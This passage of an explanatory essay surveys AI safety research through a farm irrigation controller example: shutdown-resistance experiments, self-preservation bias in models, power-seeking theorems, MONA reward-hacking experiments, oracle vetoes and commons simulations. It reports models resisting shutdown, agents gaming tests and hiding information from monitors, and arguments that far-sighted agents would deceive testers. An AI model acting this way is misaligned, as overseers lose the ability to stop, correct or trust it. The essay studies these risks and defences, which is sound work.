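Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment, which Thorstad discusses in detail. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted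 in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that this instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind thought the models had simply received conflicting instructions. When they told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which nobody came to harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one of the 13 models.

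These are good reasons not to infer a will to live. They do less to answer Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no will to live either. It resists being turned off because that would stop it from finishing its task, and these models plausibly resisted for the same reason. The experiments also show that a clear instruction can outweigh that reason, at least in these models. Whether a farm machine stops when told may therefore depend on whether somebody wrote such an instruction in advance.

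*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) avoided conflicting instructions by asking models for a recommendation. Each of 23 models saw two AI systems' test scores and said whether the newer system, which was slightly better on average, should replace the older one. Each model answered twice with the same figures, once in the role of the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The study measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing it but replacing it when playing the new one. This rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 of the models. It was highest when the two systems scored almost equally. More reasoning reduced it, in one small model from 86% without written reasoning to 42% with it.

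That is strong evidence of bias, but not necessarily of a bias towards survival. The models may just have favoured the role their instructions gave them, which would also explain why they favoured installing themselves as strongly as avoiding removal.

Other evidence points to imitation. University of California researchers found that models sometimes act to preserve other models, according to Fortune (2026). They suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, in which people protect those they care about, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves an agent working out that it can't reach its goals when it is off. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to stay on in a test does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. But a controller that blocks its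 off-switch is equally hard for the farmer to stop, whether it does so by imitation or calculation.

### How agents deteriorate

While researchers debate whether AI agents protect themselves too much, present-day agents often fail to stay in working order. An agent's underlying language model usually stays fixed during use, but its stored notes keep changing. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested what happens to these notes over 50 simulated working sessions. They asked the same kinds of questions after session 8 and at intervals up to session 50. With a recent model, gpt-6-luna, three ways of keeping notes failed very differently:

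| Type of memory | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Out-of-date answers about facts that had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records, which the agent searches | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Notes that the system keeps condensing | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

The searchable records kept every entry, but similar entries accumulated until the agent often found the wrong one. The condensed notes reflected changes but lost nearly everything else. Replacing the older gpt-4o-mini with gpt-6-luna cut the share of lost facts from 76% to 9% when the model managed its own notes, but it made no difference to the 37-point fall with searchable records.

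Routine upkeep can cause damage. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained an agent's notes, as a company might during an upgrade. In the worst case, the agent lost an extra 64% of its stored facts compared with an agent that kept its old model.

Users may not notice the decline. When the researchers asked for work that depended on a remembered fact, most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the system asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of cases. A controller using a pump's safe speed from before a repair could run the pump too fast without giving any warning. The sessions were artificial, and fifty of them are weak evidence about decades of use, but there is no obvious reason for the problem to stop growing.

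AI agents can also fail for reasons other than limited memory. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, agents ran a simulated vending machine business for months. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. The failures did not tend to begin when the model's working memory filled up. Newer models may well be more reliable.

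### Self-care without self-preservation

A harmless machine should look after its pumps, its records and its off-switch, and keep some capacity free for repairs. It should also tell people when it is deteriorating, since the agents in these tests rarely did. It may wear itself out if the people responsible decide the job is worth it, as when a farmer fighting a fire runs the pumps until they break. Those people should also decide whether it continues to exist.

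Shutdown can't always be instant. If the farmer presses stop while a valve is open, the controller should close the valve first, and a machine running a hospital's ventilators should hand over to the staff before shutting down. A machine could use this delay to stay on. Designers can prevent this by setting a maximum delay in advance and giving people a second switch that cuts the power at once and that the machine can't disable.

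## Long-horizon planning: foresight and power

A controller that maintains its pumps and stops when told can still empty the aquifer. Whether it does depends partly on the discount factor, γ, which determines how much the distant future counts in its decisions. Raising γ can save the aquifer, but also gives the controller more to gain by staying in charge.

### What year 50 is worth today

Suppose the controller has a perfect model of the aquifer, must choose one pumping rate at the start and keep to it, and is rewarded only for the water it delivers. Pumping 20 units a year yields a total discounted reward of 20 + 20γ + 20γ² + …, which equals 20/(1 − γ). Pumping 40 units a year yields twice as much for 50 years and then nothing, for a total of 40(1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ). Draining the aquifer therefore yields more reward if γ⁵⁰ is less than ½, or γ is below about 0.986.

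| γ | Pump 20 for ever | Pump 40 until the aquifer is empty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,272 | Drain |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 1,580 | Conserve |

Both controllers predict exactly when the aquifer will run dry. The one with a discount factor (γ) of 0.98 drains it anyway, because water delivered after year 50 adds too little to its total discounted reward.

The effect of a given γ also depends on how long each step lasts, because the agent applies γ once per step. If the controller decided daily, a γ of 0.99 would give a reward one year away less than 3% of its full weight. To value the future as much as the patient controller in the table, it would need a γ of about 0.99997.

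If it could change its rate, even the patient controller would run the aquifer down to 2%, as described earlier. At γ = 0.99, that plan is worth about 2,778, far more than keeping to either fixed rate.

### A similar dispute about climate change

Economists have argued over much the same number. A government that spends money now to prevent climate damage in a century has to decide how much that damage matters today. Many economists use a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

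r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate, δ is how much less a benefit counts just because it comes a year later, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. A rate of r corresponds to a γ of 1/(1 + r).

In his 2006 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3%, r is 1.4%. William Nordhaus preferred values that fit the returns people earn on investments, such as a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. With growth of 2%, r is 5.5%. This difference largely explains why Stern called for much faster cuts in emissions than Nordhaus did.

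The farm's break-even rate is also about 1.4%, so Stern's figure makes the two pumping rates almost equally good, while Nordhaus's makes draining worth nearly twice as much. But part of each figure assumes that later generations will be richer, which is a doubtful reason to discount water, since a rich valley may need it as much as a poor one. If only δ counts, Stern's value makes the gentle rate worth about ten times as much as draining, and Nordhaus's still slightly favours draining.

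Choosing γ for a long-lived machine is thus partly an ethical decision about people not yet born. Engineers often base the choice on training instead, because agents tend to learn faster and more reliably when γ is lower.

### What a patient controller gains by staying on

Suppose that the farmer plans to switch the controller off after 30 years, and that the controller could disable the switch now at a cost of 10 units of water. It can still choose only between the two fixed rates. Its best totals, before subtracting that cost, are:

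| γ | Switched off after 30 years | Never switched off | Gain from staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 199.8 | 200.0 (draining) | 0.2 |
| 0.98 | 909 | 1,272 (draining) | 363 |
| 0.99 | 1,041 | 2,000 (conserving) | 959 |

The controller with a γ of 0.8 leaves the switch alone because it gives almost no weight to year 31. The most patient controller would conserve the aquifer but has a strong reason to disable the switch. The one in the middle would fail to conserve the aquifer and also has a reason to disable the switch. With these numbers, both faults occur at any γ between about 0.89 and 0.986, so a designer can't avoid them by choosing a moderate value.

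Making the patient controller accept its shutdown date does not help much either. It would then pump 40 units a year until the farmer switched it off, because water left in the ground after that earns it nothing. By then the aquifer would have lost 600 of its 1,000 units.

All this assumes that the controller's reward counts only the water it delivers, and not the farmer's wishes.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

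An agent doesn't have to want water to have a reason to stay switched on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in certain settings most reward functions give a far-sighted agent a reason to keep its options open. Turner also worked on the attainable utility penalty, which uses a related measure of what an agent could achieve.

A hypothetical farm controller can either switch itself off for good or stay on. If it stays on, its next step is to settle permanently into one of three ways of running the farm. Each state has a different reward, chosen at random. An agent with a γ of 0 looks only at the next state, so it is equally likely to prefer "off" or "on". An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time ignores the states it passes through and heads for the best of the four permanent ones. "Off" is the best a quarter of the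 time, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on. With 1,000 ways of running the farm, that share would rise to 1,000 in 1,001.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their formula, the power an agent has in state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of (V(s) − R(s))

where V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which it can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of ½, because the agent has to accept whatever reward that state carries. The "on" state has a power of ¾, the average value of the highest of three random numbers.

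The proof that far-sighted agents tend to avoid shutdown needs several conditions:

- the task setting has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in;
- the agent's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more;
- the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time;
- the permanent outcomes open to it if it stays on include a matching copy of those it would have if it shut down.

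A related result holds for every γ but requires a closer match between the two sets of options. Turner and colleagues use "most" in a specific sense. They show that, for any reward function, at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards among the states favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If turning left means that a ghost kills the player at once, a far-sighted agent will usually avoid turning left, because staying alive lets it reach thousands of other outcomes. This is true even though most possible reward functions look nothing like the game's own score.

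### From the theorem to trained models

Counting every reassignment equally is the most obvious weakness. Developers don't pick rewards at random, and one who gave "off" the highest reward would get an agent that switches itself off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

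Trained models also rarely have optimal policies, and they seldom know the full state of the world. A later paper, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the argument beyond optimal policies to any decision-making method that designers can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. If more outcomes are available to an agent with power, most settings will lead it towards power. But the prediction about trained models holds only "insofar as" they optimise the reward that developers trained them on. A language model that mostly imitates people, or that has learned habits instead of plans, may not optimise that reward.

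Keeping options open is also very different from taking over a farm. In some settings, gaining power is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense leads an agent to take power from others. They only conjecture that agents with a γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

An encouraging consequence of the theorem, which Turner and colleagues point out, is that an optimal robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. An intact aquifer likewise leaves more options than a compacted one, so the same tendency discourages a patient controller from ruining the aquifer. But it also discourages the controller from accepting shutdown, which designers don't want.

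### Planners that may be impossible to test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable versions of what they call long-term planning agents, and control the resources needed to build them. They argue that such agents generally have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, even when built without reinforcement learning. They also think that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, because a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a harmless imitation can behave well until the test is over.

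The argument about testing is persuasive for an agent that can tell a test from real use. It is harder to say which agents the ban should cover. The farm's controller may plan over centuries, but it can't deceive anyone if all it can do is set a pumping rate. A regulator would have to judge how capable an agent is before it becomes dangerous, and couldn't rely on the usual tests to do so.

The ban would also rule out a very capable machine that spares an aquifer because it gives weight to the distant future. This leaves designers with a dilemma, since a short-sighted agent will cause distant damage whenever that serves its short-term goals, while a far-sighted one has reasons to gain and keep control.

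Designers can ease the dilemma by rewarding the controller for the state of the aquifer each year, whoever is running the pumps. The controller would then lose no reward by handing over to someone who managed the water equally well. But if it predicted that the farmer would manage the aquifer worse, it would still have an incentive to stay in charge, and that incentive would grow with the weight it gave to future rewards.

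### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known figures about AI and time come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily plan two hours ahead, or even work for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

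METR's original tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that those tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, or about two working days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which puts the doubling time in the earlier data at four months. Models still do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

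ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The lengths are less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 16 hours could be anything from 7 to 37. Equal multiples of length also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

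Agents also finish less of their developers' everyday work than METR's figures might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

None of these numbers measures how far ahead an agent values outcomes. A very simple program with a γ of 0.99 per year gives weight to water it will deliver in fifty years, even though it couldn't do a two-minute programming task. A model that can finish a month's work may give no weight to what happens afterwards.

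Task length may still matter for the dilemma, because developers who train agents on longer tasks usually reward them for later results. An agent on a two-day task has time to benefit from disabling a monitor on the first morning, but it has no reason to think about an aquifer that runs dry in fifty years. Like the controller with a γ of 0.98, it could have a reason to resist control but none to prevent distant damage.

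### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Designers could avoid the dilemma by building an agent that doesn't plan far ahead and rewarding it for actions that somebody else expects to turn out well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent tries to maximise

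immediate reward + approval

and ignores all later rewards, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

On the farm, the overseer might be a hydrologist who deducts 1.5 points for every unit pumped beyond the yearly refill. Pumping 40 units then earns 40 − 30 = 10, and pumping 20 earns 20. The controller therefore conserves the aquifer even though it gives no weight to next year's rewards. It also has no reason to disable its off-switch, since that would mean giving up water now for rewards that come only later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step, for instance by persuading the hydrologist that a bad plan is good.

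Three experiments compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. All three involved reward hacking that takes more than one step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer's reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set where every answer was the same, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers had first told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

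In another, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone instead. It described an English teacher's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh teacher with the same income and expenses. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

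The last experiment took place in a gridworld, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera would then see the box and end the episode. Agents that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, collecting the reward twice, but agents trained with MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the overseer's approval. With larger errors, the agent had to look further ahead itself to do the task at all, but the researchers still found a planning length at which it performed well without cheating.

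### What this costs, and where it can fail

Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA's drawback to losing "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but they recognised it as brilliant after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Developers who use MONA give up good strategies that people don't understand along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues think today's systems are too weak to justify this loss, and recommend the method mainly for future systems far more capable than people.

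MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so each step must be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm before someone evaluates it. It also only removes an incentive, so a model that picked up long-term goals elsewhere, for example from human writing, could still pursue them.

Approval also has to be based on a prediction. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened after a second, unchanging model read the rewritten loan applications, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone. This restriction would make little difference on the farm, because nobody can wait fifty years to decide whether this year's pumping deserves a reward. But it puts all the responsibility on the hydrologist, and the controller will still drain the aquifer if the hydrologist overestimates the yearly refill.

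An overseer can consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this creates new problems. For example, traders who noticed the nationality hidden in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward for the agent without mentioning that it was cheating.

### Letting a predictor veto harmful actions

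Another approach leaves the agent's planning unchanged and adds a separate system that estimates the probability of harm and blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues explore the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their predictor assigns an initial probability to each of many theories of how the world works, then updates these probabilities as data arrive.

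The obvious procedure is to average the theories' predictions, but this can be dangerous when the true theory still looks unlikely. The paper therefore gives an upper limit on the real probability of harm:

probability of harm ≤ largest value of [P(theory now) × P(harm if that theory is true)] ÷ [ε × P(true theory at the start)]

The limit holds at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. This works because, as data come in, the probability assigned to the true theory has at most an ε chance of ever falling below ε times its starting value.

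Suppose the predictor starts with two theories about the aquifer and gives each a probability of 50%. In the safe theory, the aquifer refills by 40 units a year and pumping 40 does no harm. In the dangerous theory, it refills by 20, and continuing to pump 40 has a 90% chance of causing permanent damage. After some unusually wet years, the predictor gives the safe theory 95% and the dangerous one 5%. The average probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, so a rule that blocks anything above 10% would let the pumping continue. With an ε of 0.1, the upper limit on the probability of harm is 0.045 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or 90%, and the same rule would block the pumping. This limit equals the true probability of harm if the dangerous theory is true, but if the safe theory is true, the farmer loses half the water without preventing any harm.

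In practice, nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows what probability the true theory had at the start. Designers would have to assume a minimum. If they assumed 1 in 1,000, the limit in this example would be 450. A probability can't exceed 1, so that limit would be uninformative, and a cautious predictor would block nearly everything.

The proof also assumes that the predictor's set of theories includes the true one. If every theory in the set models the aquifer as a tank that always refills, the limit is zero and the predictor approves the pumping. The predictor also has to evaluate the controller's policy over decades, because each day's pumping might pass when evaluated alone.

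*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also by Bengio and colleagues, develops the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI". It would explain observations, answer questions and honestly estimate its own uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. This is a sensible division of labour, because a predictor can forecast events fifty years ahead without gaining anything from being in control then. The proposal depends on whether developers can train a very capable predictor without it acquiring goals.

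A veto doesn't remove the agent's reasons for seeking control. A far-sighted agent that aims to drain the aquifer has a reason to look for plans that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. Farquhar and colleagues compare training an agent against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. Designers should therefore be wary of training an agent on the predictor's verdicts. They could also combine the two approaches by having a short-sighted agent propose one step at a time, which would have little reason to deceive the predictor that checks it.

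Either way, the aquifer's safety depends on how accurate the judge's forecast is. Some mistakes would show up early. If a hydrologist or predictor expected the aquifer to stay full, the forecast would be wrong by 20 units after the first year, and a farmer with a gauge would notice. But there would be no such warning on this farm of the compaction in year 50, so the judge would have to learn about it from aquifers that people have already ruined elsewhere.

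## Damage to the wider environment that builds up across many systems

An accurate forecast for one farm can still miss the damage that many farms do together. Suppose 1,000 irrigation controllers share an aquifer that holds 1,000 units of water, and a regulator lets each take up to 0.1% of that original amount a year. Each takes 0.05%, half its limit, so together they take 500 units a year. The aquifer refills by only 20 units a year, so it falls to 520 units after the first year and 40 after the second, and runs dry in the third.

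The limit fails because it doesn't depend on the number of controllers. With 20 controllers, 0.1% each would add up to exactly the 2% that flows back every year. With 1,000, the safe limit is 0.002% each.

AI systems have already done damage in roughly this way. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the programs that AI developers use to collect training data from the web. Competing programs sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down, although nobody was trying to attack them.

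### Stocks that stop recovering

Living stocks differ from the aquifer because their growth depends on how much is left. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each year's catch doubles, up to that maximum. If 1,000 boats, each run by its own AI, take 0.05 tonnes apiece, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. The fleet can therefore take 50% of the fish every year without lasting harm, although the same percentage ruined the aquifer.

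Now suppose that each boat takes 0.051 tonnes, just 2% more, and that the fish stop breeding if fewer than 25 tonnes remain, perhaps because they can no longer find mates:

| Year | Fish at the start | Catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 98 | 51 | 47 |
| 3 | 94 | 51 | 43 |
| 4 | 86 | 51 | 35 |
| 5 | 70 | 51 | 19 |

The fleet could restore the lake completely by staying in port for one year after any of the first four catches. The fifth catch takes the stock below the threshold from which it can recover, and staying in port no longer helps. The fleet also gets little warning, because the lake has lost only 6% of its fish by the start of the third year, and in a real lake nobody would know exactly where the threshold lay.

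### Why a penalty on one agent misses the collapse

The baseline for an impact penalty on one boat is usually a world in which only that boat stayed in port. If one boat had done so for all five years, about 20.6 tonnes of fish would have been left after the last catch instead of 19, and the stock would still have collapsed in the same year. The penalty therefore penalises each boat for a small loss of fish but not for the collapse, even if the agent looks far ahead and doesn't discount the future. At least 20 boats would have had to stay in port to prevent the collapse.

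Likewise, even if every machine needed a cool planet, as Lovelock's do, each could correctly conclude that its own heat made almost no difference.

Penalties on single agents work better where damage builds up smoothly. If each extra tonne of fish caught harms the other boats by the same amount, designers can penalise each agent for all the harm its own catch does to others, much as a pollution tax does. A thousand small penalties then add up to the total harm. Designers need to base λ on that harm. If they tune it by watching one boat, it could easily be too low, because one boat does so little visible damage.

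One way to account for an agent's effects on others is to tie its reward to what they will be able to do later. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to an agent's reward based on the future rewards that others in the same task setting can expect. Designers choose the term's weight, and varying it in small gridworlds produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), illustrates the idea with a robot chef in a student kitchen. The robot should clean up after cooking and leave some milk if others may need it.

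This improves on penalties that consider only the agent's own options, because the robot leaves milk even though it has no use for it. But in the follow-up, only one AI learns while everyone else follows fixed policies. A boat trained this way would treat the other 999 boats as part of its environment. However much it cared about them, it would correctly predict that staying in port would leave them slightly more fish each year but not prevent the collapse.

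Designers could instead ask what would happen if every agent of the same kind did nothing. The comparison would then reveal the collapse, because the lake would stay full without the fleet. But someone would have to decide which agents count as the same kind and find out how many there are, and a single boat may have no way to do either.

### What a shared budget would have to contain

A shared budget limits the total instead of each agent's part. For the aquifer, it would need at least:

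- a measurement of how much water there is and how fast it returns;
- a total for everyone who pumps, including farmers who use no AI, with a margin for error;
- a rule for dividing the total, and for dividing it again when more users arrive;
- a record of what each user takes that the users cannot alter;
- someone with the authority to lower the total and to stop users who exceed their share.

Suppose the measured refill of 20 units could be too high by 5 units. A cautious limit on total pumping would then be 15 units. If farmers without controllers pump 5 of these, the 1,000 controllers can share the other 10, or 0.01 units each. If another 1,000 controllers are added, each share falls to 0.005 units. Shares should belong to a farm or company, not to a program, because otherwise anyone could get more water by running more copies of the program.

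In this example, each controller had been taking 0.5 units, fifty times its new share. A budget can save the aquifer, but it can't provide enough water for every farm. Calculating impact wouldn't settle which farms should stop irrigating, so people would have to decide.

### The GovSim experiments

Agents might also agree on a limit by themselves. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this with the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), in which five copies of one language model share a resource for up to twelve simulated months. In the fishery scenario, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. From a full lake, the five agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each a month without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers.

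Each month, the agents choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Two other versions use the same arithmetic in different settings. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, and each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of a river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus managed this in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight weaker models never did, and most of those usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Overuse rose by 22% when the researchers stopped the four best models from talking to each other. Adding a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit also disrupted agreements, and cut GPT-4o's survival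 rate from 53% to 33%.

The researchers then tried "universalization", which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They put a sentence in each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups lasted four months longer on average, which is a large effect. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it. When the researchers asked models individually how much to take, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the moral question from the effect of being given the number.

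### Newer models

GovSim's original results come from models that are long out of date. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with a few runs per model. GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months with or without the extra sentence, while several weaker models did better only with it. In mixed groups, strong models could lead a weaker one to take less.

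More capable models still fail under some conditions. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a renewable pool of money for twelve rounds. When the agents had equal powers, groups of GPT-5 agents and groups of o3 agents each preserved the pool in all five runs. The GPT-5 groups also preserved it in all five when one agent, the "boss", chose last but could take no more than the others. When Borah removed that cap by replacing the boss with a "king" who could take everything that was left, GPT-5 failed in all five runs and o3 in three, while the older GPT-4o succeeded every time. The success rates aren't comparable with GovSim's, because Borah's agents also earned a share of whatever remained in the pool each round, which made restraint more attractive.

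In runs where the pool survived a king, the king sometimes took very little until the last round and then a large share, which makes sense for an agent whose rewards stop after round twelve. In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues reported a late failure that makes less sense. They gave language models long, simple tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource or keeping a quantity near a target. In some runs, the model did well at first, then began to maximise a single quantity and seldom recovered, so a short test would have missed the failure.

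It is also unclear whether more reasoning makes agents better at sharing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to make choices that were rational for the individual but bad for the group. The models played a game in which they paid into a common fund, so the result may not apply to a fishery.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that reasoning helped, though in an uncomfortable way. Eight recent models played a version of the fishery in which each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. Some groups could also write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table gives the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving:

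| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking, just enough overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking to less than five agents need | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain with plentiful fish is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. When fish were too scarce for everyone, letting the agents reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups had expelled at least one member. Giving groups a reserve of 100 units at the start led to the same success rate, and ten of the eleven groups that succeeded this way kept all five agents. The reserve served much the same purpose as the margin in a shared budget.

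Leadership is another possible remedy. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had agents in a version of GovSim elect a leader each round, whose policy then guided the group. With eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, 63% of groups with elected leaders lasted all six rounds, and none without a leader did. Of the groups with a permanent leader who valued the group's welfare, 90% lasted, while none with a permanent competitive leader did. The leader's aims seem to have mattered more than the election. An election is useful mainly when nobody knows those aims in advance, and the agents did tend to vote for candidates who favoured the group.

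### Hundreds of agents

A thousand controllers probably can't discuss things the way five agents can. Willis and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 anonymous agents that could not communicate. They asked three small recent models to write either collective or selfish strategies for sharing a renewable stock, and then to turn each strategy into a program. If every agent took as much as it could in the first round, the stock was permanently depleted.

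Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. In groups of four, users ended up with 91% of the achievable welfare, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible outcome. In groups of 64, they ended up with 15%, and only 19% of them still asked for collective strategies. This is plausibly because a careful small group keeps its stock and visibly prospers, while careful agents in a large group lose out to selfish ones who share the same stock. The researchers present the result as a sign of risk, not a forecast, because real users also have other reasons for choosing an assistant.

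Large numbers of agents may also be copies of a few models. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies acting at the same time without communicating tend to make the same choice. If one boat's AI decides that today is a good day for a slightly larger catch, the other 999 may decide the same. Trying to predict the others doesn't help much, because each copy just repeats its own reasoning. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out a division of labour from the situation they could all see and take the part that matched its publicly known role. In GovSim without discussions, this raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

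Similarity between systems could therefore be useful. "What if everyone did this?" is a moral question for a person, because other people may well do something else, but for one of 1,000 identical controllers it is close to a factual question about what will happen next. An agent could use the answer only if it knew roughly how many copies existed.

### The electricity that AI uses

An AI that never made a harmful decision would still use electricity. Data centres, which house the computers for AI and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would raise their share of the world's electricity demand from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3%.

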